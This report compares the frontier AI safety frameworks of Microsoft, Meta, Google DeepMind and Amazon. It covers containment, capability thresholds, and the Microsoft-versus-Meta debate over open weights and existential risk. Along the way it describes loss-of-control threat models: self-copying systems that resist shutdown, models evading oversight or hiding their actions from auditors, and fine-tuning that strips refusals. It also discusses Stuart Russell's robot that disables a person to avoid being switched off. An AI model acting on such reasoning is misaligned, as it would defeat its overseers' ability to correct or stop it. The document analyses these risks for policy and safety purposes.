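# How Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and Amazon justify and limit their frontier AI work

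## The four companies, how they release models, and the terms in dispute

Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and Amazon all build frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Each has also published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and deciding how to respond. They disagree about which risks deserve the effort. Microsoft AI speaks of containment, which means limiting what an AI system can do and reach so that people keep control of it, whatever its values. Meta has argued for openness and against the idea that AI threatens human survival. Google DeepMind ties its safeguards to levels of capability, and Amazon says little. In this report, a company's "safety doctrine" means its public account of which AI dangers matter and what it will do about them, together with the rules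 it publishes.

### The developers

Microsoft's own models carry the prefix MAI and come from its Superintelligence team. The team's leader, Ali Farhadi, describes its long-term mission as self-sufficiency, according to Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). Its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, appeared in June 2026, according to Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026). In November, Microsoft added a batch that includes models for coding, cybersecurity and images, as Microsoft AI announced in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). A much larger general model, MAI-Base-2, had finished only the first stage of its training by mid-October, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Microsoft also owns shares in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s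 GPT-5.6 using less compute* calls this position complex, since the two companies now compete.

Meta brought its model development together in Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Its reputation for openness comes from Llama, a family of models released between 2023 and 2025 whose trained parameters outsiders could download. Meta makes its money from advertising, and it relied on other companies' clouds, including Azure and Amazon's, to offer Llama to business customers.

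Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging the London laboratory DeepMind with its own Brain team. Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, which Google uses in its search engine and other products. Google Cloud sells access to Gemini and to outside models, including the Claude models from the AI company Anthropic.

Amazon's artificial general intelligence group developed Nova, the company's current model family, which Amazon introduced in December 2024. Amazon offers Nova through Bedrock, its cloud model service, alongside models from other developers. These include Claude, made by Anthropic, in which Amazon is a large investor.

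### Three routes to the user

A developer can keep a model on its own servers and let people use it through an app or a programming interface. Every request then passes through those servers. If the developer discovers a problem, it can retrain the model, tighten a filter, close an account or switch the model off. The change reaches every user at once, though the developer cannot take back answers the model has already given.

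When a cloud provider resells a model, the customer's account is with the provider rather than the developer. An Azure customer using an OpenAI model, for example, has an account with Microsoft. The developer can supply a corrected version or stop supplying the model, but its contract with the provider determines how fast that takes effect and how much the developer can see of a particular customer's activity. The provider can also cut a customer off, and each company can assume that the other is watching.

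Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. After release, the developer can publish a better version, put a stricter licence on the next one, or take down its own download page, but none of this changes the copies people have already downloaded. Those people can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for the other release routes, because the developer cannot later correct what the tests missed in those copies.

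Microsoft has recently blurred these lines. In June 2026, Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) announced that outside services such as Fireworks and Baseten would carry MAI models, and that developers would be able to tune the weights themselves. By November the company was licensing weights to business customers, which The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* likens to open weights with possibly greater security and control. The control comes from requiring the licensed weights to run only in Azure, as Dobler (2026) describes in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*. Customers can change the model but not run it elsewhere, and Microsoft can presumably still stop it running. An ordinary open-weight release lets users both change the model and run it where they choose.

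### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a model for a harmful purpose. The model need not be faulty, just as a locksmithing class need not be badly taught for a burglar to misuse it.

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developer did not intend. Something similar happens with people. If a call centre manager pays staff by the number of calls they finish, some will learn to hang up on difficult callers, which the incentive rewards but the manager did not want. Closing a customer's account can stop that customer from misusing a model, but it doesn't help when the model itself is the source of the problem.

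Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. It can happen without anyone, including the system, intending harm. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, since people may still be able to switch off a badly behaved model, and loss of control can also have other causes. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a research non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, describes a case in which terrorists or a rogue state deliberately release AI systems that can acquire resources and copy themselves. METR warned that such systems might be impractical to shut down if they had even a few human helpers. This case starts as misuse and ends as loss of control, which is one reason the companies' arguments about the two so often fail to address each other. Governments have taken the possibility seriously, at least on paper.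 The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists a model's ability to evade human oversight alongside help with chemical and biological weapons.

### Thresholds, safety cases and marginal risk

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a framework requires further review or safeguards. Similarly, many countries require riders to pass another test for motorcycles above a certain engine power, whether or not they have ever had an accident.

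A developer can still deploy a model that crosses a capability threshold if it judges its safeguards good enough. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all four companies belong, separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the model could enable extreme harm if deployed without extra safeguards. The second is whether, with safeguards in place, the remaining risk is low enough to deploy the model or train it further.

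A safety case is one way to set out the judgement. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a given deployment is acceptably safe. A structural engineer who wants to remove a wall writes something similar, listing the loads, specifying the beam and showing by calculation that the ceiling will stay up. Her conclusion applies only to that wall, and a safety case likewise applies only to the deployment it covers.

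Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other available models and tools. The idea is sensible, but the result depends on whether a developer compares its model with the tools that existed at a fixed date or with those on the market today. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that both baselines have drawbacks. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it can handicap a careful developer while rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", because each release can raise the baseline for the next. For illustration, if every company accepted releases that raised the existing level of risk by 5 per cent, ten successive releases would raise it by about 63 per cent without anyone breaking a rule.

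### Where responsible scaling came from

Under responsible scaling, a developer must have stronger safeguards in place before it deploys or further develops a model that passes a set capability threshold. Anthropic credits the suggestion to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. Anthropic was the first major AI company to adopt such a policy. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* gives the adoption date as 19 September 2023.

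Anthropic modeled its 2023 policy on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put a chess program at level 1. Level 2 was for models that showed early signs of danger, such as giving bioweapon instructions that were too unreliable to use or no better than what a search engine could find. Anthropic thought its own models at the time belonged there. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic promised not to deploy a level 3 model if expert attackers, trying their best to break its safeguards, found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It noted that this went further than promising to run the test. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would have to pause training until the safeguards caught up.

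METR describes what such a policy needs in more general terms. A developer should name the abilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections it needs against them, the tests that would give early warning, what it will do if protections fall short, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments. METR's example is a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If the developer cannot reliably stop users from extracting that help, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot stop thieves from taking the model's weights, it must secure them as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security improves.

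METR favored this approach because it thought people who disagree about AI could agree on it. Development could continue until tests showed danger, which would suit those who think the worry is premature, and the commitment to stop at that point would address the concerns of those who expect catastrophe. METR said the tests had to be accurate and acknowledged that the science behind them was very new.

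METR also saw that careful developers might slow down while careless ones pushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer keep scaling if it believed its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The clause is candid, but it weakens the commitment to pause during a dangerous race, when a pause would matter most. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

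### What the companies promised at Seoul

Governments quickly took up the idea. Around the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, six companies published outlines of their safety policies. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and Amazon among them. A firmer promise followed on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the next summit, in Seoul, when the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that sixteen companies, again including these four, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

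*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, committed each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they would stay below them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

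That last promise is strong, but the conditions around it leave each company much discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold details that are too commercially sensitive, though it should still share more with trusted bodies such as governments. It may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why. The thresholds are supposed to be clear enough for someone to assess whether a company has breached them, but nobody is appointed to do so and there is no set penalty. In the UK government's release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments and said that regulation would have to accompany them.

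The companies also didn't need to share a doctrine to sign the same text. In his statement in that release, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, promoted Llama 3 and called wider access to the technology essential. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, focused on transparency.

Google DeepMind published the first version of its safety framework a few days before the Seoul summit, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon published theirs afterwards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies by December 2025, when European and Californian rules had begun to address the same issues. METR found capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment in all four companies' documents. It found conditions for halting development in Microsoft's, Meta's and Google DeepMind's, and did not list Amazon's. On that reading,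 Amazon's framework covers only part of the Seoul promise, which applied to developing models as well as deploying them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A company's public statements show what it professes to believe. When Microsoft released its November 2026 models, for example, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, said that alignment was a top priority, according to the Indian Express. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A company's written rules contain promises that outsiders can hold it to.

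Microsoft AI reports that one of those models, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2 per cent of the cost per task. Microsoft chose the benchmark, and a high score on it is evidence of the model's skill, not its safety.

Release decisions show what a company does. Microsoft, for example, at first gave its new cybersecurity model to only a small group of customers. Holding back a product costs money, so this decision is stronger evidence than an interview. But it does not reveal the motive, because a company worried about hackers and a company running an ordinary product trial would both limit access in this way.

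## Microsoft's argument for containment and its written rules

Mustafa Suleyman wrote about containment before he joined Microsoft. He co-founded DeepMind and later ran Inflection AI, a start-up most of whose staff Microsoft hired in 2024. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar while at Inflection, containment means the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology at any stage of its development or use. Suleyman expected both AI and synthetic biology, the book's two main subjects, to spread, because useful technologies get cheaper and nearly always spread. He feared catastrophe if they spread unchecked, and a surveillance state if governments clamped down hard enough to stop them. To avoid both outcomes, he proposed safety research, audits, control over the supply of advanced chips, and treaties.

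Containment was then a job for whole societies. Two years later, Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, applied the word to AI systems themselves. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds human performance at every task, would probably keep improving itself.
2. Its makers would therefore have to contain and align it constantly, forever, and so would every other company and government that built one.
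3. Nobody knows how. Suleyman writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer.
4. A more limited kind of AI could deliver almost all the benefits, such as better medicine and cheaper energy.
5. Developers should therefore build the limited kind.

He calls the limited kind humanist superintelligence. His argument depends heavily on step 4, and his best evidence for that step is medical. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 per cent of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case challenges, while human doctors solved about 20 per cent at most. But MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that coordinates general-purpose language models. Its score shows how useful a medical product can be, but not that anyone can have the medical skill without a powerful general model underneath.

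In January 2026 Suleyman added on X that containment has to come before alignment, though people talk about the two as a package. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* reports his view that containment enforces limits on a system, while alignment concerns its values. Without the limits, he said, alignment amounts to "asking nicely". Containment is like keeping an unfamiliar dog on a lead, which works whether or not the dog turns out to be friendly.

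A lead works because the owner is stronger than the dog, but Suleyman worries about systems that become smarter than their owners and keep improving. He admits that robust containment doesn't exist yet, so in practice much of his containment consists of choosing not to build systems that would be hard to contain.

### What a contained system would do without

Suleyman would limit such a system in three ways. It would have too little autonomy to act for long without human direction. It would not improve itself without limit. According to NDTV Profit, he said on a podcast that a system that improves itself, sets its own objectives and operates independently of people is "the anti-goal". He also wants to keep the scope narrow, with a series of systems for particular domains instead of one that beats people at everything.

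The limit on scope is the loosest. Suleyman says only that humanist superintelligence will "tend towards" the domain-specific, and the first application he lists, an AI companion for everyone, is very general. It would help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, and would adapt itself to each person's life. This doesn't contradict him, but it suggests that the limit will not exclude much that Microsoft wants to sell.

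Until late 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all tasks) on its own and capped the size of the models it could train (Fortune, 2025). Suleyman published his essay when he announced the team that would use this new freedom, and he ended it by inviting people to apply for jobs. The timing doesn't make the argument wrong, but Microsoft set out its case for limits just as it became free to build larger models.

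### Rivals who skip the limits

Even if Microsoft builds only limited systems, another company can still build unlimited ones, possibly sooner because it doesn't accept the same limits, and everyone is then affected by the result. This is a serious problem for Suleyman in particular, because he says containment needs everybody to take part.

Suleyman concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. He calls this a collective action problem, and his answer is for companies and governments to coordinate, starting with openness about what each is trying to build. By September 2026 he was more specific, saying in an interview with Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that labs should disclose how capable their models are to responsible third parties. Anthropic had just promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees.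 Suleyman said labs had discussed the idea for years but still had to find a neutral evaluator, define the work, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that other labs were preparing.

Suleyman has also defended regulation. He told CNBC that it is the normal next step for a technology that people need to trust, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. This is a better reply than disclosure alone, which could reveal that a lab is about to build something dangerous but wouldn't give anyone the power to stop it. In his essay, Suleyman doesn't say what Microsoft would do if coordination failed and a rival went ahead, which is when Microsoft's own limits would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

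### Which models the written rules cover

Microsoft's promises are in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company wrote the first version in February 2025, following the Seoul commitments, and revised it in February 2026. No later version appears to have come out.

The framework tracks five capabilities. Two could help an attacker, either with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with destructive cyberattacks. "Advanced autonomy" is the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. "Harmful manipulation" is the ability to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. "Loss of control" covers a model that undermines people's control of it, for instance by deceiving them. Microsoft added the last two in 2026.

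Most models never face Microsoft's full set of tests. The company first screens a model with what it calls a leading indicator assessment, and it has changed its rules on which models need one. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft promised to screen any model that it was building for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and any model whose initial training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It acknowledged that the amount of computing was an imperfect guide to ability and said it would revisit the threshold as training became more efficient.

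The 2026 version leaves legislators to decide most of which models Microsoft screens. Microsoft now screens any model that falls under laws on frontier models, such as the EU's AI Act and the California and New York statutes. Outsiders can check this more reliably than they could check Microsoft's expectations. But Microsoft has dropped the old catch-all for models it simply expected to be very capable, and it may commit to screening fewer models if a legislature repeals or narrows one of these laws. The laws also rely heavily on training compute to decide which models they cover. Mint reported that in October 2026 Suleyman told staff Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the compute. The claim rests on Microsoft's own private tests. If it is right, compute is becoming a less reliable measure of what a model can do.

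A separate rule covers fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually for a particular purpose. Microsoft screens the resulting model if fine-tuning used more than one third of the compute that went into the base model. If the base model comes from another company and Microsoft doesn't know how much compute went into it, Microsoft assumes 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The cases below use invented figures.

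| Base model | Compute used for the base | Compute used for fine-tuning | Threshold | Does the rule require screening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own | 9 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Microsoft's own | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Another company's | Unknown | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Another company's | Known to be 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Another company's | Unknown | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

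The first four cases involve the same amount of fine-tuning, but the answer depends on the size of the base model and what Microsoft knows about it. For a base model of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is ten times higher if Microsoft knows the true figure. This could matter for OpenAI's models, because Suleyman could hardly have claimed to use a quarter of OpenAI's compute without some idea of the total. The higher threshold would therefore presumably apply if Microsoft fine-tuned that OpenAI model.

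The rule also won't cover most of the fine-tuning that worries safety researchers, because training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to build it. As a partial remedy, Microsoft promises to repeat a model's full assessment if something materially changes the risk, such as letting people fine-tune the model. That promise should apply to the weights Microsoft now licenses to business customers, provided the model has already had a full assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic models that Microsoft resells through Azure without retraining appear to fall outside the framework, which Microsoft says governs the development of its own frontier models.

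### From benchmark scores to a decision

The screening uses benchmarks in six areas: general reasoning, science and mathematics, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, advanced software engineering, and a combined category of autonomy, planning and tool use. Each benchmark must be hard enough that the best models typically score below 70 per cent, test a broad ability instead of a commercial application, and have enough questions that luck doesn't decide the result. Microsoft runs the screening during and after initial training, after later training and before deployment, then at least every six months.

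None of these benchmarks includes questions about weapons. Microsoft reasons that models develop general ability before dangerous ability, so a model with mediocre scores is unlikely to be much help to a weapons-maker. The company says it would like to screen for dangerous abilities directly once the tests are good enough.

A model that shows "frontier capabilities" in the screening goes on to a deeper assessment. In 2025 Microsoft defined the term as a significant jump past the best existing performance in one area, or better than frontier performance in most areas. Under that definition, a model that only equalled its strongest rival could have skipped the deeper assessment. The 2026 version keeps the term but no longer defines it. This closes the loophole on paper, but nobody outside the company can tell which scores would trigger the deeper assessment.

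In the deeper assessment, testers try to find the most a model can do. They may fine-tune it, connect it to tools or have several copies work together, and they are supposed to allow for the resources a real attacker would have. Outside experts sometimes test the model themselves and sometimes only review Microsoft's results. The assessors may also consider how much the model adds to tools people already have, including open-weight models. This measures marginal risk against a baseline that shifts as those tools change, so it can lead to the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

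Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical on each capability. For biological and similar weapons, a model is low if it only repeats public information, and medium if it gives some help to an expert with a PhD working on a known threat. It is high if it gives meaningful help to someone with an ordinary science education working on a known threat, or to an expert developing a new one. It is critical if it makes a known weapon much easier for a person with little skill, or meaningfully helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. For autonomy, a model is low if it can do software work that takes a person less than an hour, and medium if it can do a few hours' worth. It is high if it can do several days' worth of general work, and critical if it can automate the whole process of AI research at a fraction of the human cost.

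These descriptions are specific enough to debate, but they don't define "meaningful" numerically. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because the science is new and models differ. Without numbers, two honest assessors could rate the same model differently, which matters because a medium rating allows deployment under the company's ordinary AI rules and a high rating does not.

If a model rates high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards and test it again until the rating falls to medium or lower. The safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for abuse and releasing the model first to trusted users. A model trained to refuse can therefore be rated less capable even though it still has the same knowledge, so the lower rating is reliable only if the refusals are.

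Staff then write a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance. They must argue that the safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. This argument is close to a safety case. The executives, or people they delegate to, make the final decision. They are also supposed to check that the recommendation is a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, but nobody outside Microsoft can veto the decision.

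Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will "pause development and deployment" until it can. The promise is stronger because it covers development as well as release and, unlike METR's 2023 proposal, has no exception for a race with a dangerous rival. However, Microsoft does not say who would decide to pause or what evidence would show that a safeguard had failed.

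### Loss of control has no threshold

The appendix to the framework has a table of the four ratings for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but only a short paragraph for loss of control. In it, Microsoft says it is studying methods, looking for ways to test a model for this risk before deployment, and working out what level of risk to accept. The paragraph on manipulation is almost identical.

The omission matters because the deeper assessment rates a model by comparing it with the thresholds in the appendix, and a high rating triggers further review and extra safeguards. Without thresholds for loss of control, a model cannot rate high for that risk, however worrying its behaviour. Executives could still decide to pause, since the promise to pause covers any risk they cannot mitigate, but no test result would oblige them to.

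Microsoft deserves some credit for admitting this. Good tests for loss of control are hard to design, and an arbitrary threshold could give false comfort. In 2025 the company did not track the risk. Still, the head of its AI division had called containment and alignment the urgent challenge of the century three months before the company wrote in its rules that it was looking into the risk. The change log links the 2026 revision to the EU's code of practice and the laws in California and New York, but doesn't mention humanist superintelligence.

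Neither version of the framework uses the word "containment" or includes the limits that Suleyman describes. Microsoft measures autonomy but does not cap it, because even a critical rating leads only to further review and safeguards. No rule confines a model to one domain. The closest thing to a physical barrier is in the security rules, under which Microsoft encrypts model weights and restricts who can access them. For critical models, it also expects to limit the bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. Microsoft wrote these rules to prevent theft, though a slow connection would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere.

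### The code of conduct

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which is closer to Suleyman's language. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the draft's Human Control Requirements. A model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must stay within its permitted task, use only the access it needs, and stop when the permission expires. It must not set its own goals, get around restrictions or hide its actions from auditors. A business that deploys the model can adjust much of its behaviour, but can't switch these requirements off.

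The code finally puts limits on autonomy in writing, but most of them are alignment by Suleyman's own distinction. The code is a training manual, so a model that obeys a shutdown request does so because of its training. In January, Suleyman had described relying on that as asking nicely. A containment rule would cover things outside the model, such as a computer account that lacks the necessary permissions or an off switch that works regardless of how the model was trained.

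In its code, Microsoft promises guardrails and monitoring. It also says it will not let its models communicate in ways that people cannot readily understand, either with other AI systems or in their chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) explains that the aim is to let researchers or automated systems follow what the models are doing. Microsoft listed automated monitoring of chains of thought among the safeguards in its 2025 framework. It left this out in 2026 without mentioning the change in the log, though it may well still do the monitoring.

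Microsoft is also developing tests for 15 behaviours in the code. One scenario checks whether a model told to stop a file transfer does so without deciding on its own to undo the part it has already finished. This is sensible to test, but the published examples are artificial conversations that Microsoft generated with MAI-Thinking-1. They can show whether a model gives the right answer when someone describes the situation, though it is harder to determine how the model would behave with real access to a company's files.

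The code is not yet binding. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not trained its current models on the code, and it opened a six-week public consultation. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company planned a revised version for late 2026, to guide development from 2027. According to InfoCom, Microsoft accepts in the draft that safety may require giving up some generality, autonomy or capability. This is a larger concession than it makes in the framework.

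### Suleyman's statements since October 2026

The code rules out pursuing legal personhood or rights for Microsoft's models, and Suleyman told CNBC in September that an AI which believed it had rights would be much harder to turn off. In November he said he would consider giving AI models rights if he saw evidence that they were conscious, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*. The two positions are compatible, since he can object to training models to imitate consciousness without deciding what real evidence of it would mean. But the later remark makes humans' claim to control AI depend partly on a question that Microsoft itself calls unsettled.

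His other theme was self-improvement. He said that using AI to improve AI is a dangerous capability that makes him "really, really nervous". Abhijith M B (2026), who covered the remarks in *Really, really nervous*, pointed out that Microsoft was meanwhile adding AI agents to Windows 11. Self-improvement is the one danger on which his speeches and the company's rules nearly match, because a model that could automate AI research would rate critical for autonomy, and Microsoft would then have to add safeguards before deploying it. But a company can use such a model to build the next one without releasing it, and the framework has no separate rule for models that Microsoft uses only in its own laboratories.

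## Meta's argument for openness and its written rules

In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta letter dated 10 August 2026, founder and CEO Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous scenario is one in which labs keep powerful models for their own use, because nobody else would have a system able to check the labs' models.

Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, have made different arguments about AI risk. Zuckerberg argues that AI is safer when everyone has it. LeCun argued that current AI isn't the kind that could threaten humanity. People often conflate the two, understandably, since LeCun also campaigned for open models. But neither argument depends on the other. Someone could think AI extremely dangerous and want to spread it for that reason, so that no single owner could dominate everyone else.

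### Why Zuckerberg thinks open models are safer

Zuckerberg made his case for openness in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that openness helps prevent accidental harm because outsiders can examine and test a model when they have its weights, and that open-source software has a good security record because so many people look at it. On deliberate harm, he argued that governments and large institutions have more computing power than criminals, so defenders should have the advantage if everyone runs models of a similar generation. He added that models learn from information already on the internet, so people should judge a model by how much it adds to what a search engine already provides.

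Inspection works less well for models than for software. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and publish a fix. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, though outsiders who have them can run experiments that aren't possible on a hosted model. Publishing a fix also protects people less. Someone who doesn't update ordinary software is usually the person at risk, but if a model turns out to be good at helping people make weapons, an attacker can keep the old copy and use it to harm others.

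Zuckerberg developed the more important part of the argument, the balance of power, in his August 2026 letter. He wrote that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but that everyone's systems would become more secure if everyone had one. This is plausible for software, because people can use the same skill to find a security flaw and to fix it. He pointed out that Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, had used widely available open models to patch its systems after a recent security incident.

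The argument that defenders with more computing power can stop attackers is much less plausible for biology. A defender with a thousand times the attacker's computing power might design a vaccine sooner, but would still have to test, manufacture and administer it, while the attacker only has to succeed once. Zuckerberg replied that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have. He wants governments to control the physical materials and approve new medicines faster, and he said that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy".

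That adjustment would come too late for weights that people had already downloaded. Controlling materials is the stronger part of his reply, because it would work whatever happened to the weights. But Meta can't control materials, so the safety of an open model with dangerous biological skills would depend on governments having already done so.

Other critics doubt that Meta is offering people power at all. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that an agent supplied by one of the world's largest platforms isn't the same as personal control over AI. Downloadable weights partly answer this objection, since people who hold them no longer need Meta's permission. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that governments should pause advanced AI development and steer companies towards controllable tools. Zuckerberg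 mostly presents a choice between AI for a few and AI for everyone, but Aguirre's proposal is a third option, in which governments limit what anybody builds. Zuckerberg responds that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead.

### LeCun's case against existential risk

LeCun's argument is partly about ability and partly about motive. On ability, he held that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, have no real grasp of the physical world, no lasting memory and little ability to plan. He often compared them unfavourably with cats. When the Wall Street Journal asked him in October 2024 whether AI would soon become powerful enough to endanger people, he called the idea "complete B.S."

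He also had a mathematical reason to expect such models to reach a limit. If each word a model writes has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1 per cent, a 100-word answer has about a 37 per cent chance of staying on course, and a 500-word answer less than 1 per cent.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the model can't recover from mistakes. A model that can run its own code, see it fail and try again may make many mistakes and still finish the job. Meta now releases models for this sort of work. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) describes Muse Spark Open, from October 2026, as a model for long software jobs and for agents that need little human help. LeCun could fairly reply that mistakes are unusually easy to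 fix in programming, because a computer can check the answer, and that none of this amounts to human-level intelligence. But a model could break into a hospital's computers without understanding the physical world as well as a cat does.

Anthony Zador and LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. In their view, humans evolved that wish, but machines will have the drives their designers choose.

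Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected in an online exchange with LeCun that year. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a probability *p* that someone switches the robot off on the way. The robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves that person alone and 1 if it disables them first. It will therefore disable them whenever *p* is above zero, even though it has no wish to dominate anyone.

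LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would give it that goal without safeguards. He is right about the example, because if the designer adds a penalty *c* for disabling people, the robot expects 1 − *c* from doing so and leaves them alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. But the designer has to think of disabling people beforehand, along with every other harmful shortcut, and a more capable machine will find more shortcuts. Engineers also don't write a modern model's goals down as a formula. They train the model and then try to find out what goals it has learned. LeCun expected them to correct mistakes as they went, as they did with jet engines. That works if the early failures are small enough to learn from, which those who fear catastrophe doubt.

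### Whether LeCun still speaks for Meta

LeCun no longer speaks for Meta, and on superintelligence he had stopped doing so before he left to start his own company. In July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". LeCun's view of language models contradicted both claims. Meta added loss of control to its written rules in April 2026, and in August Zuckerberg called humanity's control over AI the ultimate question of the balance of power.

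Zuckerberg keeps some of LeCun's outlook. He complains that AI developers talk too much of doom, and he hopes that many AI systems will keep one another in check. He wants billions of people to have agents that serve each person's goals, and several labs to build models with different values. He writes that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This doesn't follow, because such use would show only that people trust their agents, and trust can be misplaced, as it was when thousands of investors trusted Bernard Madoff for decades.

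Zuckerberg is more worried about AI that improves itself. He writes that such a system could in theory get 100 or more times as much intelligence from each gigawatt, and so outweigh everyone else with only a fraction of the world's computing power. To prevent this, he proposes that labs and cloud companies devote the "significant majority" of computing power to people's own goals.

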